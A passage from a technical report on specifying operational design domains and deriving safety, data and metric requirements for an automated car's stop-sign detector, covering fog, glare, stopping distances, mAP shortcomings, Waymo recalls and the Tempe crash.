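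The light classes are too coarse for a camera. A lamplit street at 10 lux and a gloomy afternoon at 1,000 lux both count as low ambient light, although the camera receives a hundred times as much light in the afternoon. A manufacturer should therefore divide that class further, especially around the light level at which its detector begins to miss signs.

For glare, the angle between the sun and the camera's direction matters more than the sun's height alone. With a level camera, the cosine of that angle is the cosine of the sun's height multiplied by the cosine of its bearing from the road ahead. A sun 10 degrees above the horizon and 30 degrees to one side is therefore about 31 degrees from the centre of the image. Hawkins lists glare angles of 0, 30 and 60 without a unit or a reference line, so an engineer would have to add both before a tester could reproduce them.

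Fog has the most useful definition, based on the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5 percent of its original strength. In uniform fog the loss compounds with distance, so the share of light left after a distance d is 0.05 raised to the power d/V, where V is the optical range. Hawkins requires the detector to find stop signs from 80 metres away, where 79 percent of the light remains if the optical range is 1,000 metres, 30 percent if it is 200 metres, 9 percent if it is 100 metres and less than 1 percent if it is 50 metres. Weather services use the word fog for any optical range below 1,000 metres, so it covers both conditions that hardly affect detection and conditions that make it practically impossible.

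### Why the same fog affects a camera and a person differently

The definition uses 5 percent because that is roughly the contrast at which a person can still pick out a dark object against the sky. Khastgir warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at the wavelengths people see. For other sensors, the effect of fog, smoke or dust also depends on the wavelength and on the particles' composition and size.

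Fog affects even an ordinary colour camera differently from a driver's eye. Suppose the camera records brightness in 256 steps and, in clear air, the white letters on a stop sign are 100 steps brighter than the red around them. In fog with an optical range of 100 metres, that difference shrinks to about nine steps at a distance of 80 metres, while scattered light brightens the whole picture. Sensor noise of a few steps then blurs the edges of the letters. A driver adapts to the brightness and knows where to expect the sign. Water droplets may also sit on the camera's lens while a wiper clears the driver's view. But the camera does not always do worse, because software can stretch the remaining contrast and a detector trained on foggy images can learn to use differences that a person would overlook.

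To set a fog limit, a manufacturer therefore has to measure the optical range at which its own camera and detector stop meeting their requirements, rather than rely on advice to human drivers. Hawkins also wants the detector to do at least as well in fog as a competent driver, which requires measuring human performance under the same conditions.

Results from artificial fog also need to be converted before they can set a limit in the ODD. Hawkins reports that the chosen detector meets its target up to a setting of 0.5 on a scale of image haze, but a car on the road cannot measure that setting. If 0.5 meant that haze had removed half the contrast, it would correspond to an optical range of about 346 metres for a sign 80 metres away and about 173 metres for a sign 40 metres away, so the same altered image could support two quite different limits.

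### Rules for combining and omitting conditions

Khastgir notes that interdependent limits, such as a lower top speed in rain, are hard to express in a checklist with one "yes" or "no" per condition but can be stated in a written rule.

Conditions that an ODD leaves out can matter as much as those it lists. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that *OpenODD*, a format from the standards association ASAM, has a restrictive mode, which excludes anything the ODD does not mention, and a permissive mode, which includes it. The difference would matter for one of the ODDs that Khastgir reproduces, from the Capri project's trial of automated vehicles at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. It allows wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, and light or moderate snow, by day and night, but does not mention fog. The vehicles could not drive in any fog under restrictive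 mode, but could drive in fog of any density under permissive mode. For perception, restrictive mode is the safer default because an omission then limits when the vehicles can run instead of putting people at risk.

Small wording errors can also be serious. One of Khastgir's example ODDs allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 metre. Taken literally, this allows only bends with a radius under two millimetres. Khastgir presumably meant a curvature of up to 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 metres. Software that checks the road against the ODD may not catch the mistake, as a person would. Connected Places Catapult, a British centre for transport innovation, also recommends in *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) that every ODD be tied to one version of the language it is written in, since a later version could change what a term includes without anyone noticing.

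### The 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example

Hawkins lists six environmental features that the detector must handle. Rain and fog can each be absent, low, medium or high, and glare can be absent or come from one of three angles. Ambient light is normal, bright or dark. The sign can be fully visible, 10 percent hidden or 50 percent hidden, and its damage can be absent, minor or severe. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for data on "each viable combination" and leaves the project to decide which are viable.

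Few of the combinations are physically impossible. Sun glare cannot occur in the dark, so excluding it there would remove 432 combinations (three glare angles at one light level). Those combinations stay in if "glare" includes oncoming headlights, which Khastgir counts as a source of light and which dazzle most at night. Rain and low sun occur together when a shower passes under a partly clear sky. High rain with high fog accounts for 108 combinations and is probably rare, but a manufacturer would need weather records from the route to justify leaving it out.

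The other exclusions are choices about the service. The table counts each one separately.

| Exclusion | Combinations removed | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|
| High fog | 432 | No trips on the foggiest mornings |
| High rain | 432 | No trips in downpours, and some interrupted by sudden showers |
| Glare from straight ahead | 432 | Some roads closed to the car at certain hours |
| Darkness | 576 | About a quarter of a London service that runs from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and half of it in December |
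| Signs 50 percent hidden | 576 | Regular inspections and hedge-cutting at every junction |
| Severely damaged signs | 576 | Regular inspections and quick repairs |

Excluding all combinations with high fog, and all those with sun glare in the dark, leaves 972 combinations. Subtracting the two groups separately would give 864, because the 108 combinations that belong to both would be subtracted twice.

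Losing even a few operating hours can disrupt a service. Suppose fog exceeds the limit for three hours on 20 mornings a year. A service that runs 16 hours a day would lose 60 of its 5,840 annual hours, or about one percent, but every car in the area would stop at once during the morning rush. Low sun is easier to plan for because the operator can calculate months ahead when it will shine along a given road, though not whether clouds will cover it.

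Excluding hidden or damaged signs is different because the car cannot enforce the exclusion alone. To recognise that a hedge covers half of a stop sign, the car must first detect the sign. Unless a map lists the sign or someone inspects the junction, the exclusion does not stop the car from driving there. A manufacturer that removes 576 combinations in this way does less testing without making the road any safer.

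The total also depends on how finely Hawkins divides each feature. Eight fog levels instead of four would give 3,456 combinations for the same weather. As long as "high" has no value in metres, the manufacturer can exclude high fog and decide later whether that means visibility below 200 metres or below 50. The total doesn't determine the number of tests, since one combination may need hundreds of images and another only a few.

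### Experts, data, probabilities and very small ODDs

Tables such as Hawkins's rely on experts, who usually choose the conditions early in development. Experts can include dangers that no one has recorded, but they find it hard to specify the interactions among many conditions. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the boundary from data recorded during operation.

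Each recorded set of conditions becomes an anchor point with a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The score for any new conditions is 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the values of all the anchors' functions at those conditions. If two anchors give 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give zero, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conditions belong to the ODD if their score reaches a threshold, which the method sets using held-back records and a stated tolerance for excluding acceptable conditions. If conditions known to be outside the ODD score too high, the method narrows the functions near them.

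This avoids a problem with drawing a simple envelope around the data, which can include untested conditions. If a car has driven at 80 km/h on dry roads and at 50 km/h in rain of 20 mm/h, a straight-sided envelope around these points includes 65 km/h in rain of 10 mm/h, even if nobody has tried that combination. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on synthetic benchmarks and a real aviation case. They also proved that the same data produce the same boundary regardless of order, and that under stated assumptions the volume of the region converges as data accumulate.

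Neither test involved road vehicles or stop signs, and the method depends on the judgement of whoever labels the records. It also merges near-identical records, so the number of times a condition was recorded does not affect the boundary. One uneventful drive in thick fog can therefore extend the ODD as far as a hundred such drives, even though one good drive is very weak evidence of safety when a camera system misses signs only occasionally.

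This boundary does not specify how often each condition occurs, which Wiesbrock (2026) adds in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. To show why these frequencies matter, the report uses the example of software that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives 94 percent accuracy, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86 percent. At the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, accuracy is 90.7 percent. Changing the share of foggy images in a test can shift a stop-sign detector's score in the same way.

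A full probability table for Hawkins's example would need 1,728 entries. Wiesbrock's method starts with the frequency of each level, 21 numbers in this case, and functions that describe how conditions depend on one another, such as low sun being less common in rain. Algorithms then calculate the remaining probabilities. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on a complex ODD for automatic trains, with tracks, signals, weather and crossing roads. Testers can use the result to build representative tests, but its value depends on whether the frequencies are right.

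Even when test data are representative, a detector's average performance can hide its complete failure in a rare condition such as thick fog. Occurrence probabilities help estimate overall risk, but they don't replace Hawkins's requirement that the detector meet its target across the whole range of conditions.

Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, divide an ODD into "micro-ODDs" narrow enough to test systematically. Their example is a simulated shunting locomotive moving from one track to another in a Munich rail yard, around midday in clear weather. They divided the task into four micro-ODDs and used cubes as obstacles instead of modelling people, animals and wagons. Eight arrangements and seven sizes, from no cube to one with three-metre edges, gave 56 runs.

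The locomotive's lidar-based detector found cubes with edges below two metres but missed larger ones, because its default settings did not group their laser points into one object. On curves, the locomotive stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track because its map had only 27 points for a 1.5-kilometre route and put the track in the wrong place. When no cube was in the way, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. The runs were useful because they showed that very large obstacles were a difficult condition, which few experts would have listed.

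The cubes suit a system that only needs to know whether something is in the way. They cannot replace stop signs, because the system must also know what a sign means. The micro-ODDs are easier to apply to stop signs. A team could begin with one junction, a clean sign and dry daylight, and then add fog. It would also need tests that cross from one micro-ODD to the next, since a car can enter a fog bank halfway through its approach.

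### Conditions nobody listed

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, list many factors to consider in validation and warn that no such list is likely to be complete. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the list covers social norms, the freshness of map data, and rare events such as police traffic stops, as well as weather and roads. ISO also accepts that no practical operational design domain (ODD) covers everything a car may meet.

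Adding conditions to the ODD helps only up to a point. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) warns that a more complex ODD can cause a combinatorial explosion of scenarios. Restrictive mode automatically excludes any condition the ODD does not list, but the car has no sensor that detects whether a condition is unlisted. For example, if a shop hangs a red octagonal lantern over a junction, the detector receives an image containing a red octagon, with nothing to mark the lantern as unlisted.

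It also matters whether an unexpected input lies outside the ODD or only outside the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. Other inputs, such as a British stop sign behind unusual foliage, are inside the ODD but cause problems because developers could not collect suitable data or build a model that handles them. In these cases, the manufacturer has to improve the detector or openly change the ODD.

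### Limits the car cannot measure

A precise limit protects people only if the car can tell when it has crossed it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how a system that leaves its ODD without noticing may keep driving normally while no longer able to reach a safe stop. If an error then occurs, stopping safely may depend on luck. Near a boundary, the car could also cross back and forth many times without noticing.

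NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo driverless taxi in the United States detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The car had perceived the water correctly but responded wrongly. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads when flood risk was elevated. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

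A month later, another empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. According to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*, the street flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert, and Waymo's weather monitoring partly relied on such alerts. The restriction covered flooding but used a signal that could arrive too late. An ODD limit for fog has the same weakness if the car takes its visibility figure from an airport several kilometres away.

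### Exclusions as excuses

A manufacturer can also use an ODD to avoid counting failures. If a car runs a stop sign in fog, its manufacturer could say that the detector met its requirements because fog lies outside the ODD, even though this makes pedestrians in the junction no safer.

Koopman and William Widen reject this reasoning in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that safety cannot end at the boundary of the ODD because someone, by default the automated system, has to keep the vehicle inside it. This responsibility includes refusing to start a trip in excluded conditions and responding acceptably when an unforeseen event suddenly forces the car out. *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, treats the frequency of such forced exits as a safety measure. His newsletter article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of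 Safety* criticises companies that use "edge case" to play down failures. Even a rare case calls for a safe response at the time and an engineering response afterwards.

Defenders of the concept can reply that limits make automated driving manageable. *Operational Design Domain*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a parking feature confined to a geo-fenced campus, where developers know the conditions in advance. It also considers a system unsafe once it operates outside its ODD. ISO 34503 answers part of Koopman's criticism by calling for fallback manoeuvres and tests outside the ODD. But the criticism still holds for monitoring the conditions. The standard's scope leaves out requirements for this, so a manufacturer could comply and still write limits that its car cannot enforce.

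Narrowing an ODD after a failure can be legitimate. A June 2026 recall letter from NHTSA (2026) stated that Waymo's software could let cars enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Regulators can also impose such limits. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from state freeways and that further recalls followed in November.

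These restrictions took Waymo's cars off certain roads and reduced its business. When a manufacturer excludes fog, glare or damaged signs, an assessor can check whether the exclusion also changes where, when or how fast the cars drive. If it doesn't, the cars still meet those conditions, and the signs they miss there should count as failures.

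## Turning vehicle hazards into requirements on the camera system

A car that reads stop signs has to detect nearly all of them inside its operational design domain (ODD), and its manufacturer has to specify what fraction is enough. Hawkins starts with what the vehicle could do wrong and works down to a score that engineers can calculate for a trained model. The table shows this derivation for the stop-sign detector.

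| Step | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives into a junction without stopping |
| Triggering condition | Low sun behind the sign hides its face from the camera |
| Vehicle-level requirement | The car misses no more than a set number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Perception requirement | The detector finds the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres |
| Model metric | Mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 |

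A detector can meet the figure in either of the last two rows and still violate the requirement it came from, in the row above them.

### Hazards and what sets them off

In ISO 21448, a hazard arises from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so a missed detection is not a hazard by itself. If the camera misses a stop sign, the car may still stop if its map records the sign. The standard calls a weakness a single-point functional insufficiency if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point one if it does so only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. A detector that fails in low sun could have a multiple-point insufficiency at a mapped junction and a single-point one at a temporary stop sign that the map does not record.

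Unnecessary braking is also a hazard. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for potential triggering conditions and judge whether the system's response to each is acceptable. If it isn't, they can improve the system, restrict the function or have it hand control to the driver. The search can begin with a known weakness, such as a camera's limited range of brightness, or with a road condition, such as a wet street at dusk. In *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Wan (2025) found no mature method for doing this systematically.

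Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, work through an automated parking example in which the hazard is a failure to detect an object adequately. They split the path to harm into events (an object is present, the system detects it, the car brakes, the car collides) and list the conditions that affect each. Fog, rain, lighting and the sun's angle affect detection, while a wet or snowy surface affects braking. They give the conditions units and limits, such as fog classes that range from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60 metres.

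When applied to a stop sign, this method shows that the camera has to find the sign from further away on a wet road, because the car needs a longer distance to brake. This is easy to overlook, since a wet road may not change the camera's view of the sign.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used simulated runs to refine the limits automatically. Two of the resulting rules contradict each other, so an engineer still has to read such rules before anyone relies on them. At 60 km/h in dry weather, under the same light, fog and sun, one rule places the car outside its ODD and the other inside.

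### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean sign on a dry road in daylight | A sign in front of low sun, which the detector missed in tests |
| Unknown | An unusual signpost that nobody tested but the detector handles well | A neon light whose reflection changes the sign's colour on wet nights |

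The neon light becomes a known scenario as soon as an engineer writes it down, so it only illustrates what a team might discover later. *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the software company Ansys, describes converting unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones as a priority of SOTIF work. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the manufacturer has to prove that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and that unknown, unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely.

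These two tasks need different requirements. For low sun, an engineer can specify the angle at which the detector must still find a sign. That isn't possible for a scenario nobody has thought of, so only a general limit, such as missed signs per 1,000 miles, covers it. That limit is an acceptance criterion. To argue that the car meets it, the manufacturer sets validation targets, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour.

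### How far away the car must see the sign

The distance a car needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. Hawkins wants the car to stop comfortably from its highest assumed speed with the worst braking expected on a poor road surface, but gives no values for speed, delay or braking. The table assumes a delay of one second.

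| Speed | Distance during the delay | Total, braking at 3 m/s² | Total, braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 46 m | 62 m |
| 70 km/h | 19 m | 82 m | 114 m |
| 97 km/h (60 mph) | 27 m | 147 m | 207 m |

Hawkins's requirement applies within 80 metres of the sign. With gentle braking at 3 m/s², that is enough distance to stop from speeds up to about 69 km/h. If a slippery road limits braking to 2 m/s², the maximum speed falls to about 58 km/h. On a British country road with a 60 mph limit, 80 metres is little more than half the distance needed, even at 3 m/s². An assessor should therefore ask which speed and road surface an 80-metre figure in a safety case is based on.

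A car that detects the sign late can brake harder. At 70 km/h, a car that detects the sign 50 metres ahead has about 31 metres left after the delay and must brake at 6.2 m/s². It can do so on dry tarmac, but the driver behind may not react in time.

The delay must also include the time the car spends collecting frames to confirm a sign. At 20 frames per second, waiting for ten frames takes half of the assumed one-second delay, which leaves half a second for computing, deciding and building up brake pressure.

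Camera requirements must specify viewing angle as well as detection range. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes work by Ye and Wang that derives both from the geometry of motorway entrances. The same reasoning applies at a junction, where a sign three metres to the side of the camera's line of travel is about 4 degrees off centre at 46 metres but 31 degrees at 5 metres. A long-range camera with a 30-degree field of view would lose sight of the sign 11 metres before the car reached it. The car then needs a second, wider camera or has to store the sign's position.

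### What the example requires of the detector

Hawkins writes three safety requirements (SR) for the detector and translates them into two machine-learning requirements (MLR).

| Requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95 percent of frames with a sign within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Report no stop sign where none exists, in more than 99 percent of frames |
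| SR3 | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| MLR1 | Reach a mAP of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs |
| MLR2 | Keep that mAP across the listed ranges of rain, fog, light, obscuration and damage |

SR2 is presumably meant to limit false stop sign detections to fewer than 1 percent of frames. Hawkins writes that the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which could be read literally as allowing false detections in 99 percent of frames.

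Even that limit allows many errors. A camera that runs at 20 frames per second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a detector just inside the limit could report false signs in about 720 of them. If these errors occur in isolated frames, the car can ignore them by waiting until it detects a sign in several frames. But 720 frames add up to 36 seconds, so the detector could instead mistake nine advertising boards for stop signs for four seconds each. The car might then brake for no reason nine times an hour.

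SR3 is hard to meet if the car judges distance from the sign's size in the image. If a sign 0.75 metres wide covers 19 pixels at 80 metres, an error of one pixel in its width changes the estimated distance by about 5 percent, or 4 metres. With this camera, the distance error from one pixel stays within 1.2 metres only when the sign is closer than about 42 metres, but a car at 50 km/h needs to begin responding at 46 metres. The manufacturer would need finer measurement, a sharper camera, or help from a map or another sensor.

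### From frames to signs

SR1 is measured in frames, whereas a vehicle's failure to stop is measured in missed signs. Hawkins links frames to signs through a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but does not publish that number. The use case derives the number through an analysis in line with ISO 26262, although a limit on missed signs in a fault-free system fits the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448 better.

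If the car meets 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one, the allowed miss rate is 1 percent. At that rate, a car that drives 10,000 miles a year would miss ten stop signs, which is acceptable only if a map, or a system that detects crossing traffic, prevents most of the consequences.

Whether SR1 keeps the car within this budget depends on how the missed frames are distributed. Suppose the car has ten frames to confirm a sign and must detect it in at least six. If every frame has an independent 5 percent chance of failure, the car will fail to confirm about one sign in 16,000, so a 95 percent detection rate would be ample.

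If the errors are fully correlated, the detector finds a sign in all ten frames or in none, so a 5 percent miss rate per frame is also a 5 percent miss rate per sign. The detector still meets SR1, but it misses five signs per 1,000 miles, which is five times the budget.

Between these extremes, suppose a detector misses 1 percent of signs completely, which uses up the whole budget. It can still miss about 4 percent of the remaining frames and comply with SR1. If those errors are independent, they add almost nothing to the number of missed signs. Under these assumptions, complying with SR1 is enough to meet the budget only if complete misses make up no more than about a fifth of missed frames.

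*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example that counts consecutive misses instead. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its tracking software drops the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row. Five more lead to a crash. If each frame independently had a 5 percent chance of a miss, the chance of missing the vehicle in any given 14 frames would be below one in a billion billion. But low sun between two buildings can dazzle a camera for 0.7 seconds, which is 14 frames at 20 frames per second.

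Pooling frames from different approaches can also hide a car that ran a stop sign. A car at a steady 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres before a sign in 5.8 seconds. If it misses the sign throughout, a tester can bring the average detection rate back to 95 percent by adding 109 seconds of frames from a car waiting in front of a clearly visible sign.

A manufacturer can avoid these problems by basing the requirement on whole approaches to a sign. For example, the system might have to confirm the sign before the car is within stopping distance of it on at least 99 percent of approaches, with separate results for fog, glare and darkness. Testing this takes more work because each approach counts as only one test, however many frames it contains.

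### What a single mAP figure hides

The next step is to turn requirements about signs and distances into a score for the model. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) calls translating broad perception goals into low-level specifications a major open issue, and mean average precision (mAP) illustrates why.

To calculate mAP, a tester compares each box from the detector with the correct box. Their intersection over union (IoU) is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) give 0.5 and 0.7 as common IoU thresholds for accepting a box as correct. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. When the tester lowers the confidence needed to report a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. The average precision for one type of object is the area under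 its precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over all types.

Hawkins uses mAP because it combines missed signs, false signs and box placement in one figure, but this lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on another. Suppose one detector reports 90 percent of real stop signs with no false reports but never finds the other 10 percent. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes MLR1 while missing twice as many signs as SR1 allows in the same images. Another detector finds every sign but produces one false report for every nine correct ones at all confidence levels. It also scores 0.90, although cars using these two detectors would behave very differently on the road.

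Averaging over sign types can hide even more. Hawkins's images contain 43 types of sign. If a detector scores 0.92 on 42 of them and 0.06 on stop signs, its mean is still 0.90. MLR1 refers to stop signs, so a tester should calculate average precision for that type alone. An assessor who receives a single "mAP" from a supplier needs to check that the tester did this.

A detection can also pass the IoU threshold and still violate SR3 because its box is inaccurate. Suppose a distant sign is 20 pixels wide and high, and the detector draws a centred box of 16 by 16 pixels. The IoU is 256/400, or 0.64, which passes a threshold of 0.5. But if the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it places a sign that is 80 metres away at 100 metres. This 20-metre error exceeds the 1.2 metres that SR3 allows.

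Hawkins recognises that the link between mAP and the safety requirements needs justification, and proposes showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument needs the reverse, that every box with an unacceptable position error fails the IoU test. Otherwise a detector can meet the mAP requirement while putting signs in the wrong place, as in the 16-pixel example.

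MLR2 is useful only if testers calculate the score separately for each combination of conditions. Even then, it does not account for correlation between frames, because mAP does not distinguish between missing 20 different signs once each and missing one sign 20 times.

### Scores that give dangerous errors more weight

Several research groups have designed scores that give more weight to errors that are more likely to cause a crash. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) start with the observation that a box placed too far away is more dangerous than one placed too close. Their score measures whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether it places the object's near side no further away than it really is. They average this with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard measure that includes mAP.

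In an earlier simulation study, the group measured how closely several scores correlated with how often the simulated cars collided. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for the new combined score. These figures support using the new score to choose between models, but they come from the group that designed it and from simulated driving.

In a more direct test in the same work, Liao and colleagues gave errors on the near side of objects more weight when training a model that handles both perception and planning. Its collision rate fell by almost 30 percent, from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, but its NDS also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5 percent. A developer choosing between the two versions by NDS would therefore have picked the one with the higher collision rate.

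Gamerdinger and colleagues weight each missed object by how close it is to a collision and how badly someone would be hurt. The most serious error counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, so that many easy detections cannot outweigh it. In one simulated scene, the detector misses a car that approaches from the left and hits the automated vehicle. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

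Across 159 scenarios, the mean F1 score for objects was 0.974, and the mean safety score for objects and lanes together was 0.552. Every scenario ended in a collision, and the researchers used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors, so the safety score does not show how safe ordinary driving is. Part of the gap between the two scores comes from lane errors, which the F1 score does not count.

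Standard scores can also make a detector look worse than it is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first published in 2020, includes a rural scene with two objects, one of them too distant to matter for safety. Almost all the tested algorithms missed the distant object, so they scored badly on the usual measures but much better on the safety score.

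None of these scores is suitable for stop signs yet, and Gamerdinger and colleagues leave traffic signs to future work. Their weights depend on a possible collision with the missed object, but the danger of missing a stop sign is a collision with other traffic, which may be out of sight. A score for signs would need to give the most weight to signs that apply to the car's own path and to misses close to the stopping distance. Until such a score exists, the number of approaches on which the car fails to confirm a sign in time is a better basis for approval than mAP.

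### Components rated as not safety-relevant

Some components never get safety requirements because an earlier analysis rates them harmless. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity (S), how often the situation arises (exposure, E), and how easily people can prevent harm (controllability, C). These ratings determine either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D or the rating "quality management" (QM), for which the standard requires no special safety measures.

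In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that a QM rating gives too little information about AI components. Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, using a perception module that detects whether the car is on one. The module mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself, so the feature becomes available and the driver accepts it. The car then follows a wrong path and leaves its lane.

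They rate this event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM under ISO 26262. Their ISO 21448 analysis gives the same severity and controllability, but that standard requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with both ratings above zero, even if exposure is low. A one-step increase in either the exposure rating, to E3, or the controllability rating, to C3, would also change the result from QM to level A, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel may well be slower to take control.

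The study then derives requirements for the module. The module must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and calculate at least five times a second its confidence that the car is inside its ODD. If confidence drops below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, with an alert to the driver and controlled braking. The module must also be right at least 99 percent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours.

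The last two figures allow very different numbers of errors. At five decisions a second, the system makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, so 99 percent accuracy allows 1,800 errors, while the other requirement allows one. The two requirements are compatible, but the 99 percent figure is redundant unless "one false classification" means a whole episode of wrong decisions. The stop-sign requirements have the same mismatch between counting frames and counting signs.

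Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk in their example is too high and do not measure it, but their argument about procedure still holds. It applies even to parts of the stop-sign system that look harmless, such as image pre-processing, which they list among the components that often get a QM rating. In Hawkins's system, pre-processing may include resizing the image, and if that makes a distant sign too small, the detector cannot find it.

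### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so she was more than 100 metres away when it detected her, and by the formula above the car needed about 82 metres to stop gently.

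The NTSB found that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to supervise the car, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

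A requirement on detection distance alone would not have prevented this crash, since the car met it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) shows more generally, using simulated journeys, that when perception works correctly and on time, the risk of an accident depends entirely on how often the driving decisions fail.

Unstable labels could also cause the car to miss a stop sign. Suppose the detector alternates between "stop" and "no entry" from one frame to the next. In ten frames, each label appears five times, so neither reaches the six that the car needs. The car may then drive on even though it detected a red sign in every frame. SR1 permits this on one approach in ten, because wrong labels in half the frames on a tenth of approaches amount to 5 percent of all frames. The car would then miss ten signs per 1,000 miles, twice as many as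 with fully correlated errors. To rule this out, the manufacturer has to limit the time from first detection to braking and specify what the car does while the label is still uncertain, such as slowing down for any red sign at a junction.

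## Collecting data and testing in rain, fog, glare and darkness

Developers train a stop-sign detector on one set of labelled images and test it on another. Hawkins sets requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of both sets before training begins. Relevance means that the images resemble what the car's own camera will record, and completeness means that they cover the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). Accuracy concerns the labels and boxes, and balance concerns the number of examples of each type of sign. The example has five data requirements (DR), which the developers check as follows.

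| Requirement | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|
| DR1, relevance | Images represent what the vehicle's camera records | The camera was a different one, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2, relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Staff removed irrelevant German signs |
| DR3, accuracy | Each box encloses the whole sign, including any hidden part | Labellers had training, and colleagues checked random samples |
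| DR4, balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations | Staff merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| DR5, completeness | Samples for each viable combination of conditions | Staff added synthetic images because heavy rain was too rare |

DR3 matters because it affects distance estimates. Suppose a sign is 20 pixels wide and a hedge hides half its width. If labellers draw boxes around only the visible part, the detector learns to report a width of 10 pixels, and a car that estimates distance from width places the sign twice as far away as it is.

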